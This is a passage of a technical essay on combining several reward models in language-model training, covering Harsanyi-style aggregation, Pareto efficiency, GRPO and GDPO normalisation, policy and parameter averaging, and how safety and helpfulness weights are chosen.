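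Harsanyi wrote about people, but one can put reward models in their place. A policy is a lottery over responses, and developers usually train it to get the highest average reward, which matches the first two assumptions. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. Write down each member's average score for every policy. If two policies have the same averages for all members, the third assumption gives them the same combined score. The combined score therefore depends only on the members' averages.
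2. A coin toss between two policies has averages halfway between theirs. Its combined score is also halfway between theirs, because the combined score is itself an average over responses. The same holds for weighted coins.
3. The only functions that preserve mixtures in this way are weighted sums, possibly with a constant added.

The proof so far uses only the case where all members are indifferent, as in Mongin (1994). Indifference alone allows negative weights, the "at least as good" condition rules them out, and the strict condition also rules out zero weights (Nascimento, 2025, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*).

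The signs of the weights matter because indifference alone can rule out nothing. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists each person's utility for each alternative in a table and observes that, if the people differ enough, every possible combined preference is some weighted sum of theirs. The three models in the opening case differ enough, so if negative weights are allowed, a weighted sum of their scores can reproduce any scoring of the three drafts, including one that puts the scam script first.

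The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. As Greaves notes, multiplying a person's utilities by any positive number doesn't change that person's ranking, and dividing their weight by the same number keeps the weighted sum the same. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that these utilities only represent choices between lotteries and may not measure well-being, a dispute that Greaves considers largely semantic. Reward model scores similarly come from people's choices between responses, so a sum of rewards needn't be a sum of harms avoided.

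### Efficient options that no weights choose

Suppose two reward models score three candidate responses at (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). The second candidate is Pareto efficient, because each of the others is worse on one score. But no weighted average ranks it first, because with weights w and 1 − w the totals are w, 0.45 and 1 − w, and either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5.

A graph with one score on each axis shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Raising the sum moves the line outwards, and the winner is the last candidate it touches. The middle candidate lies below the straight line between the other two, which passes through (0.5, 0.5), so the moving line never touches it last. At (0.55, 0.55) it would lie above the line between the other two, and it would have the highest sum for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

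This matters when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest total, but not for a policy that can give each response any probability. Such a policy can mix responses, so its attainable average scores form a convex set. By the argument behind Wald's theorem, every efficient policy then maximises some weighted sum. As in Demski's example, a coin toss between the two outer candidates averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats always giving the middle one. The weights may still leave some options tied. With equal weights, for example, the two outer candidates and all mixtures of them have the same total.

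A rule that takes each response's lowest score would choose the middle candidate. By Harsanyi's theorem, this rule must break unanimity somewhere, and it does so here. Both reward models prefer the coin toss, giving it an average score of 0.5 and the middle candidate 0.45, but the lowest-score rule gives the coin toss an average of 0. Nascimento proves that if a combined score breaks unanimity by at most ε, some weighted sum without negative weights always stays within ε/2 of it. In this example ε is 0.45, the whole range of the lowest-score rule, so the guarantee is worthless because giving every response a score of 0.225 would come just as close.

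A developer may still reasonably prefer the middle candidate, which gives every user the guarded reply, to a coin toss that gives half of them the scam script and half a refusal. Each user would receive one of those two replies, not their average. A developer with this preference cares about something that average scores leave out.

A restricted model is an intermediate case between a list of responses and a policy that can mix them freely. Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, point out that a good trade-off may require a larger class of models than any single task does. If a small model can learn to give any one of the three responses but can't learn to mix them, its options are the same three points as before. The developer can get the mixtures back by training two models and sending each conversation to one of them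 at random, but then has to run both.

### Do linear sums "provably fail" in alignment?

Papers on training language models often claim that the Pareto front, the set of scores of all efficient options, is non-convex. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed linear weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex fronts. That is correct, as the three candidates show, but it only matters if the front is non-convex. Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that it is non-convex for language models because the scores depend on the model's parameters in a complicated, non-convex way.

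A policy's average scores can be neither convex nor concave in its parameters and still trade off along a straight line. For example, a policy with a single parameter θ might give a response scoring (1, 0) with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)) and one scoring (0, 1) otherwise. Its average scores, p and 1 − p, are S-shaped functions of θ, but they form a straight line when plotted against each other.

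*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that the same thing happens in a much more general case, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which penalizes drifting away from the starting model. The problem is generally non-convex in the policy's probabilities, but it becomes convex when one describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every choice of weights then has a single best policy, which is efficient, and every efficient policy is the best one for some weights. The criteria here are the rewards minus the penalty. The result assumes that the policy can set its probabilities freely in every situation and has some chance of reaching every situation. A real language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but nobody has proved that the result fails there.

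Lu and colleagues report better results than with fixed weights. They trained the Qwen3-8B model on mathematics problems for accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning. In one comparison, their first method raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0%, cut the average length from 701 to 619 tokens and slightly improved clarity. But this method multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest version of the model extends the front. The weights keep the same proportions, so the improvement can't come from changing the trade-off. It fits another of their explanations better, that training with fixed weights wastes effort on objectives the model has already learned. Their second method does change the proportions during training.

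Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, offer a toy example in which training on a weighted sum misses much of the front. A prompt x and a response y are both numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two pairs of rewards:

- In the first pair, the rewards are eˣ + √y − y and −sin x − y². For any prompt, the efficient responses run from y = 0 to y = 0.25. Moving the weight from one reward to the other makes the best response slide through all of them, so a gap in the front can't be the fault of linear sums as such.
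- In the second pair, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). Every response is efficient if the policy has to pick a single one, but a weighted sum only ever picks y = 0 or y = 1. Random choice makes the responses in between inefficient. At x = 0, the response y = 0.5 scores 0.25 and −0.41, while a coin toss between 0 and 1 averages 0.5 and −0.35.

Their own method maximises one objective while keeping the others above set minimums. The best policy for this problem maximises a weighted sum of the objectives minus a KL penalty, and the algorithm finds the weights by raising the weight of any objective that falls short of its minimum.

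In some settings, linear sums also miss most of the efficient options. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared methods on small grid worlds, including Deep-Sea Treasure, where a submarine looks for treasure and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. Shah and Jeewa trained the submarine with 11 settings of the weights under a linear sum, and again under a Chebyshev rule, which scores options by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many trade-offs at once. Of the 10 efficient solutions, the linear sum found 2, the Chebyshev rule 3 and Pareto Q-learning 9.

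The linear sum found two solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. With value and time both discounted for delay, the nearest is worth 1 and takes a time of 1, while the farthest is worth 18.61 and takes 8.64. The Chebyshev rule usually found one more, which is worth 1.96 and takes about 4.1. A submarine that goes for the farthest treasure in 40% of its dives and the nearest in the rest does far better, averaging a value of 8.0 in a time of just under 4.1. The solutions that the linear sum missed therefore matter only if the submarine has to follow the same route every time.

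The ranking reversed in a second world, Four-Room, which has three objectives and an unknown front. There the linear sum found 12 solutions and the Chebyshev rule 9, according to the results table (the text gives 14 and 11). The linear solutions also had a larger hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible scores the solutions dominate (71.38, compared with 49 for the Chebyshev ones). Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the number of states in this world.

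Even when a weighted average can reach every trade-off, finding a particular one can take some searching. Jiang and colleagues show that evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results, crowding some stretches of the Pareto front and leaving others nearly empty. A developer who tries ten weights and sees a gap in the results may only need to try another weight.

### Averaging rewards or averaging policies

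Suppose a developer has trained a separate policy on each reward and now wants the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. With a KL penalty, the developer can calculate that policy from the existing ones without training again. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive the rule for doing this in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y. Training on a reward r looks for the policy π that maximises

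Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the first sum is the average reward, the second is the KL divergence from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

1. Define π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.
2. Put this into the formula above. The terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. That divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.
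3. The policy πᵢ trained on reward rᵢ is therefore proportional to π₀ exp(rᵢ/β), which means that exp(rᵢ/β) is proportional to πᵢ/π₀.
4. For the reward Σ wᵢrᵢ, the best policy is proportional to π₀ times the product of all the (πᵢ/π₀) raised to the power wᵢ. If the weights add up to 1, π₀ cancels, and the best policy is proportional to π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ × … This is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

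A geometric mean is low if any of its parts is very low. Suppose one policy has learned to avoid needless refusals and another to avoid helping with fraud, and they give the three drafts from the opening case these (invented) probabilities:

| Draft | Policy trained against refusals | Policy trained against fraud | Ordinary average | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 13% |
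| Guarded reply | 39% | 49% | 44% | 75% |
| Refusal | 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 12% |

Picking one of the two policies at random for each conversation gives their ordinary average. The geometric mean favours replies that both policies are reasonably likely to produce.

The resulting policy is efficient if closeness to the starting model counts as one of the criteria, but it may not be efficient on the rewards alone. The earlier candidates at (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1) show this. If the starting model gives each a one-third chance, β = 0.5 and the weights are equal, the policy gives the middle candidate a 31% chance and averages 0.484 on each reward, while the coin toss between the other two averages 0.5.

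The rule assumes that all the policies started from the same model, had the same β and reached their optimum. Shi and colleagues show that if the policies fall short of their optimum, the loss is at most 2 × exp(C) × L in units of β, where L is the largest error in each policy's log-probabilities and C is the largest divergence from the starting model. With C = 1 and L = 0.1, that is about 0.54. The rule applies to whole responses, but their method, multi-objective decoding, combines the models' probabilities one token at a time, which they acknowledge may make the results worse.

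Without a penalty, no such rule can work. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses, A to D. The first reward gives 1 to A and −1 to B, and the second does the reverse. Of C and D, one gets ½ from both rewards and the other gets 0 from both. The first policy always answers A and the second always answers B, whichever of C and D is the good compromise, so nobody can identify the compromise from the policies. The five-group example had the same problem, since the two classifiers' verdicts didn't show that group 3 was worth flagging.

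In practice, the weights need to be chosen carefully. Shi and colleagues combined three versions of the TÜLU 2 model, one tuned for coding, one for safety and one for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With equal weights, it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone.

### Averaging parameters

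Multi-objective decoding has to run every model for every token. Averaging the models' parameters gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed this for policies in 2023, under the name "rewarded soups", and for reward models in 2024. Averaging policies' parameters is meant to produce a model that behaves like the best policy for the averaged reward.

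A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then turns the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. Averaging the logits of several models therefore gives a rescaled geometric mean of their probabilities. Shi and colleagues note that if the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is exactly the same as averaging their logits, so it gives the same geometric mean.

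This no longer holds with more layers. Shi and colleagues prove it with an example that has three responses and three rewards. Each reward gives 1 to its own response and 0 to the other two. The starting model gives all three responses the same probability, and β is 1. Each trained policy then has a logit of 1 for its own response and 0 for the others. In their two-layer network, a logit of 1 comes from multiplying a 1 in the first layer by a 1 in the second. If a policy has a share λ in the average, both numbers shrink to λ, so the logit becomes λ² instead of λ.

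With weights of 0, ⅓ and ⅔, the best policy has logits of 0, ⅓ and ⅔, but the averaged model has logits of 0, 1/9 and 4/9. The averaged model gives the three responses probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, compared with 23%, 32% and 45% for the best policy. Changing the shares used in the average can't fix this, because the second and third shares would have to be at least 0.58 and 0.82 to get the right gaps between the logits, and those add up to more than 1.

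The averaged model in this example is still Pareto efficient on the penalised rewards. Adding the same constant to all logits does not change the policy, so the model's logits are equivalent to 0.15, 0.26 and 0.59, and it is the best policy for those weights. However, its trade-off differs from the one the developer intended.

Parameter averaging can also produce inefficient models. Attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, multiply two matrices together. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so the altered model behaves like the original. But an equal average of the two models has zeros in both matrices and loses what those layers had learned about which tokens to draw on. Averaging two equivalent, efficient policies can therefore produce a worse one. Shi and colleagues tried the sign change on the last two layers of one of two T5 models,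 trained for relevance and factual accuracy. Rewarded soups performed about as well as multi-objective decoding before the change and clearly worse after it. Rewarded soups normally avoids this problem by training all the models from the same starting point, which tends to keep their parameters aligned.

On ordinary models the gap is smaller. Shi and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour and combined them with ten sets of weights. Multi-objective decoding had the higher weighted total in seven cases and rewarded soups in three. With equal weights, multi-objective decoding totalled 0.44 and rewarded soups 0.39, which is the paper's headline 12.8% improvement. However, rewarded soups scored higher on helpfulness in all ten cases, and multi-objective decoding scored higher on harmlessness and humour. None of the twenty combined models dominates another.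 With only two rewards at a time, multi-objective decoding beat rewarded soups more clearly, but retraining on the weighted reward still beat it for harmlessness and humour.

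## Who sets the weights, and what do score scales do to them?

A developer who adds up scores with positive weights gets an efficient choice, but the real trade-off may differ from the one the weights imply. Suppose two reward models each get a weight of 1. Among the replies to a typical prompt, the first model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 and the second model's 0.5. A reply that scores one standard deviation above average on both models gains 3 points from the first but only 0.5 from the second. The first model therefore has six times as much influence, and the second would need a weight of 6 to match it.

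### Where the scale comes from

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two replies' rewards depends on how consistently annotators prefer one to the other. The gap is about 3 if 95% of them prefer the same reply, and about 0.5 if 62% do. Suppose nearly all annotators reject a reply that insults the user, but they split over a reply that explains a scam in too much detail. The insult then gets the bigger gap, even if the scam explanation does far more harm. When annotators are unanimous, the training penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so the gap's final size partly depends on when the developer stops training.

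Because annotators only compare replies to the same prompt, adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the fit, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect the choice among replies to a single prompt, but it can cause problems when putting two reward models on the same scale. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 among replies to the same prompt, while the average score has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts. The standard deviation over all replies is then about 3.04. Dividing by it shrinks the spread among replies to the same prompt to 0.16, so the developer should use the standard deviation within each prompt instead.

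### Normalising the total or each reward

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, normalises rewards within each prompt. The policy generates a group of responses to the prompt. To get each response's advantage, the developer adds up its rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

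Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose there are two goals, each worth 1 point, and two responses per group. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another 0 and 2. The better response in the second group meets both goals, but GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. This gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. GDPO then normalises again across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

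The lost information doesn't affect which response GRPO favours within a group, because GRPO shifts and divides all the totals by the same numbers. This scaling changes how much each prompt counts, but not the trade-off between the goals.

GDPO does change the trade-off. It divides each reward by its own spread, so equal weights on the normalised rewards correspond to unequal weights on the original ones, and the ratio varies from prompt to prompt. For a pass-or-fail reward and a group of 16 responses, the difference between passing and failing after normalising is about 1.9 if half the group passes, but 4 if only one response fails.

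Liu and colleagues also suggest that GDPO detects differences that cancel out in the total. In their example, two of three responses meet only the first goal and the other meets only the second. With equal weights, though, GDPO gives zero advantages in this example too, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites.

A later paper, *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), applies GDPO to image captions scored for precision, coverage and language quality, and reports better results than with GRPO. It also proves that GRPO can't distinguish between responses with the same total when the competing responses are fixed, and it treats this as a defect. But a weighted sum should treat such responses as equally good. A developer who thinks one of them is better needs different weights, or a rule other than a weighted sum.

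### What GDPO changed in practice

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The reward for a correct call ran from −3 to 3 and the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1, so the ranges differed sixfold. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a version that does distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never got the format right.

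They then trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for keeping to the limit. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of overlong answers in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
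| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods gave up some accuracy on AIME for much shorter answers, but GDPO gave up less. Equal weights mean different things under the two methods, but a different trade-off between accuracy and length can't explain most of the results. Liu and colleagues tested the three models on five sets of problems, and GDPO dominated GRPO on accuracy and length in 11 of the 15 comparisons. In the other four, GRPO was more accurate and GDPO produced fewer overlong answers.

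Changing the stated weights had surprisingly little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for DeepSeek-R1-7B. With the length weight at 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it wasn't consistently higher at 0.5 than at 0.75. Only a length weight of 0.25 clearly raised the share. The researchers argue that the model learns to keep answers short first at almost any weight, because this is much easier than learning to get them right.

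A length reward that the model earned only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7% and 12.3% of answers were overlong. Lowering the weight on length then steadily increased that share. Developers therefore have to change a weight and measure the result to find out what it does.

### Weights set by hand

Many developers choose weights by judgement and then run a few tests. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o grades a model's reasoning and answers to harmful prompts with four scores from 0 to 1. The scores rate whether the reasoning assesses the danger, the response is free of malicious content, the reasoning and the answer agree, and the answer is useful. Each score has a weight of 1.

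The four scores overlap, so these weights aren't really equal. Under the grading instructions, half the mark for malicious content is for avoiding harm and half is for also being useful, so a safe answer can earn up to 1.5 of the 4 points for its usefulness. Likewise, half the mark for assessing the danger depends on the reasoning containing nothing harmful.

Sun and colleagues tested other weights for the last three scores, but ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training less stable and gave worse final results than 1:1:1. To measure those results, they used Llama Guard to judge whether the model had resisted each harmful request in two benchmarks, StrongReject and WildJailbreak. The choice of weights therefore partly reflects Llama Guard's policy, which derives from Meta's. Both benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so this test can't show whether a set of weights leads to more needless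 refusals.

They also removed some of the scores one at a time. Without the score for malicious content, the model resisted 66.4% of WildJailbreak attacks, down from 98.4%. Without the score for agreement between reasoning and answer, it still resisted 93.2%. These results show how much each removed score helps the model resist attacks, but not how much weight resisting attacks should get relative to being useful.

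*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses different weights for different kinds of task. It trains AI agents, which act through software tools, and scores them by checklist on four dimensions. One dimension, "argument safety", concerns what the agent passes to a tool, such as a password or a sum of money.

| Type of task | Tool-use safety | Argument safety | Response safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
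| Harmful | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

These weights reflect Loye and colleagues' judgement of what matters in each type of task, but they don't fully determine the reward. GPT-5.1 writes a checklist for every task and decides which dimensions apply, and a dimension that doesn't apply gets no weight. The mix of tasks also matters, because 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks are harmful and only 118 are benign. If all four dimensions applied everywhere, helpfulness would make up two-thirds of the weight on benign tasks but only about 6% on average across the training set.

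Loye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with all four dimensions and then with each one left out. The model trained on all four scored 84.1% for safety and 79.5% on a test of ordinary tool use. Leaving out response safety cut the safety score to 72.1% and barely changed the tool-use score. Leaving out argument safety raised the safety score to 90.3% but cut the tool-use score to 75.7%. A developer who looked only at the safety benchmarks would have dropped argument safety, even though it is supposed to improve safety.

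### Weights fitted to data

Developers can also fit the weights to examples of good and bad choices. OpenAI did this in 2024 with its rule-based rewards. Its researchers ranked sample responses according to a written policy on when and how to refuse, then fitted the weights of the rules so that the total reward reproduced those rankings. The fitted weights reflected the values of the people who wrote the policy. They also accounted for the scale of an existing helpfulness reward model, because the total included that model's score.

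If the examples are annotators' choices instead, the weights reflect both the annotators' values and how well each score measures its harm. Suppose annotators care equally about fraud and self-harm, but the fraud score is mostly noise. The fitted weight on fraud will then be lower, because the fraud score does little to predict their choices. The lower weight makes the total a better predictor, but someone who reads the weights as the annotators' values will wrongly conclude that they care less about fraud.

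### Weights from rating entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the weights in *ENCORE* without fitting them to any choices. They used GPT-4 to help pick ten safety rules from a list of 100. Llama 3 70B then rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule, from 0 to 1, and they trained a smaller reward model to predict these ratings, with one output per rule.

The weights depend on the entropy of each rule's ratings, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible scores. If a rule gives score z to a share p(z) of responses, its entropy is

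H = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Each rule gets a weight proportional to exp(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its scores. Entropy is 0 for a rule that always gives the same score and 2.3 for one that uses ten scores equally often. A rule that uses n scores equally often gets a weight proportional to 1/√n, so a rule that uses two scores equally often counts 2.2 times as much as one that uses ten.

High-entropy rules are penalised because they were worse at predicting which response people preferred. On the combined data, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 over the ten rules. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports a correlation of −0.89 for 20 rules with a smaller rating model.

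Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which assumes that the developer fits the weights to human choices with the Bradley–Terry penalty, starting near zero. Each training step changes a rule's weight according to how differently the rule rates the two responses in each pair. If the rule is no better than guessing, these differences roughly cancel out and its weight stays near zero. The proof treats a rule with maximum entropy as if it were guessing.

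That doesn't follow, because a rule might spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 0.5 for the worse responses and from 0.5 to 1 for the better ones. Its ratings would cover the whole scale evenly, yet it would rank every pair correctly. Conversely, if a rule gives every response the same score, its weight never changes during fitting, but ENCORE gives it the highest weight. In the earlier version, Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely and suggest that such ratings may reflect a confident judgement that all the responses comply.

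A rule that gives every response the same score can't affect the ranking, but a nearly constant rule can. Suppose one rule gives a score of 0 to one response in 100 and 1 to the rest, while another splits its scores evenly between 0 and 1. ENCORE gives the first rule a weight over a third higher, but its scores vary so little that its overall influence is only about a quarter as strong. However, a 0 from the first rule lowers a response's combined score more than a 0 from the second. This may suit a rare and serious harm such as assisting suicide, but ENCORE would treat a rare and trivial harm the same way.

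The case for ENCORE therefore rests on its results. Li and colleagues tested it on the safety part of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first:

| Weights | Overall | Requests a model should not answer | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |
| Set by a small neural network | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
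| Equal | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Random | 84.2% | 81.6% | 65.3% |

The last two columns show two of the five tests behind the overall figure. On the other three, the four methods differ by at most one percentage point. ENCORE dominated equal weights, doing at least as well on all five tests, but it didn't dominate the neural network's weights, which did slightly better on harmless requests that sound harmful. With a different base model, ENCORE scored 83.1% overall, against 77.7% for equal weights. This time the largest gain was on those harmless requests, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 68.8%.

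The weights in ENCORE reflect how Llama 3 70B spread its ratings, not anyone's view of how bad each harm is. A rule about privacy and a rule about violence get the same weight if their ratings have the same entropy. People's values enter only through the choice of rules and the human preferences that Li and colleagues used to check the method.

### Weights that change with the prompt

In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed balance between safety and helpfulness suits every request. They train models that take both images and text. GPT-4o scores each sample response five times for helpfulness and harmlessness, from −2 to 2, and each time picks one of five pairs of weights. One pair puts all the weight on helpfulness, for requests where only that matters, and another splits it evenly, for neutral requests. Wen and colleagues then shift the weights by a partly random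 amount towards whichever quality GPT-4o scored more consistently, and train a reward model on the result.

This shift mixes up importance and certainty. If GPT-4o's five scores agree on how helpful a response is but not on how harmful it is, the weight moves towards helpfulness. The response may then be treated more leniently because its harmfulness is in doubt.

The adjusted weights can also differ between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for a total of 0.8. Another scores 1 and 0, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 0.9. The second response ranks higher even though it scores lower on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness.

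On one benchmark, Pragma-VL's trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B model beat the original in 63% of decided comparisons on helpfulness and 68% on harmlessness. But Wen and colleagues also trained the model to recognise dangerous images, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the changing weights. In a more direct test, Loye and colleagues compared the fixed weights in RUBAS with weights that a language model chose for each task. The fixed weights gave safety scores between 0.1 and 3 points higher on the three models tested, and tool-use scores within a point of those from the model-chosen weights.

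Even when all replies to a prompt share the same weights, changing the weights between prompts can lead to an inefficient result. Suppose prompts P and Q are equally common, and the developer can measure the harm of each reply in units of self-harm and fraud. Lower numbers are better:

| Prompt | Reply | Self-harm | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P1 | 0 | 3 |
| P | P2 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | Q1 | 0 | 1 |
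| Q | Q2 | 3 | 0 |

On P, a reward model counts self-harm four times as much as fraud. P1 has a weighted harm of 3 and P2 has 4, so the model picks P1. On Q, it counts fraud four times as much as self-harm and picks Q2 by the same margin. Together, P1 and Q2 cause 3 units of each harm, while P2 and Q1 would have caused only 1 unit of each.

Neither reply to P dominates the other, and the same is true of Q, so checking one prompt at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. No fixed pair of weights can lead to picking both P1 and Q2, because P1 requires self-harm to count at least three times as much as fraud, while Q2 requires the reverse. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both weights on one prompt wouldn't change which reply is picked.

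Normalising each reward separately can cause a similar problem. If a group contains only P1 and P2, the normalised scores for self-harm and fraud are opposites, and the same happens with Q1 and Q2. With equal weights, GDPO then gives every reply an advantage of zero, so it does not distinguish between 1 unit of each harm and 3 units of each. If the developer gives self-harm even slightly more weight, GDPO favours P1 and Q1, which together cause no self-harm and 4 units of fraud. If fraud gets slightly more weight, it favours P2 and Q2. It never favours P2 and Q1, whereas GRPO with equal weights does. Real groups usually contain more varied replies, so the scores seldom cancel out exactly.

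A defender of changing weights can reply that harms in different contexts aren't interchangeable. Perhaps the user in P is a teenager in crisis and the user in Q is about to transfer her life savings. Self-harm in P and self-harm in Q are then separate criteria, as are fraud in P and fraud in Q. The pair P1 and Q2 is no longer dominated, because P1 causes less self-harm than P2 and Q2 causes less fraud than Q1.

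This reply works if a unit of harm is worse in one context than in another. The developer can then build the difference into the measurements, for example by counting each unit of self-harm in P as four, and keep the weights fixed. If the units already mean the same thing in both contexts, changing the weights only makes the choices inconsistent.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for RUBAS, whose scores are based on the share of checks passed. A failed check may mean an unnecessary tool call on a benign task or the exposure of someone's medical records on a sensitive one. The weights therefore have to convert checklist points into harm as well as trade one kind of harm against another, and the table of weights doesn't show how much each purpose contributes to a weight.

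## What do minimums, products, thresholds and vetoes do differently?

When a developer adds up scores, a high score on one criterion can offset a dangerous score on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as the problem with summing helpfulness and safety rewards.

Suppose three replies have safety scores on three criteria, from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. Five rules for combining the scores give these results:

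| Rule | X (1.0, 1.0, 0.1) | Y (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Z (0.6, 0.8, 0.6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 | X |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Y or Z |
| Leximin (compare lowest scores, then next lowest) | 0.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | Z |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | Z |
| Veto any score below 0.5, then mean | vetoed | 0.60 | 0.67 | Z |

Z dominates Y, but X and Z are both Pareto efficient. The mean's choice is therefore efficient here, and the objection is to the trade-off it makes.

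The weighted sum picks Z if the third criterion counts 1.3 times as much as each of the others. But if we add two more replies like X, one with its 0.1 on the first criterion and one with its 0.1 on the second, no set of weights picks Z. Z is then one of the efficient options that linear sums can't reach. The product, leximin and the veto still pick it.

### Which rules guarantee an efficient choice

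A rule is strictly increasing if raising one or more scores, without lowering any, always raises the combined score. Like a sum with positive weights, such a rule can't pick a dominated reply, even if the rule is nonlinear, because the dominating reply would score higher.

Raising any score but the lowest leaves the minimum unchanged, so the minimum isn't strictly increasing, and Y ties with Z. The minimum is still weakly efficient, because a reply that is better on every criterion also has a higher minimum. Exact ties are rare with finely graded scores, so they matter most when scores come in steps, such as ratings from 1 to 5.

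Unlike the minimum, leximin always ranks a reply above any reply it dominates, because when each reply's scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the dominating reply's scores are at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. But leximin still ranks three scores of 0.60 above scores of 0.59, 1 and 1. Like the minimum, it also assumes that a 0.6 for fraud is as bad as a 0.6 for self-harm.

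The Chebyshev rule from the submarine experiment generalises the minimum. It picks the reply with the smallest value of

max over i of wᵢ(tᵢ − sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the score on criterion i, tᵢ is an ideal score and wᵢ is a weight. With ideals of 1 and equal weights it ranks replies exactly as the minimum does, so it too guarantees only weak efficiency. Its advantage is that it can reach every efficient reply. Set the ideals slightly above the best available scores, and make each weight 1 divided by the chosen reply's shortfall on that criterion. All its weighted shortfalls are then 1, and any reply that did better would have to beat it on every criterion. Adding a small multiple of the total shortfall makes the rule strict. With a multiple of 0.01, ideals of 1 and equal weights, Y gets 0.412 and Z gets 0.410, so Z wins.

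As long as all the scores are positive, raising any one of them raises the product. If one score is 0, the product is 0, so (0, 1, 1) ties with (0, 0, 0). Negative scores are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive number. The product therefore suits probabilities better than raw reward model scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. But it removes the problem of unequal scales, since doubling all of one model's scores doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

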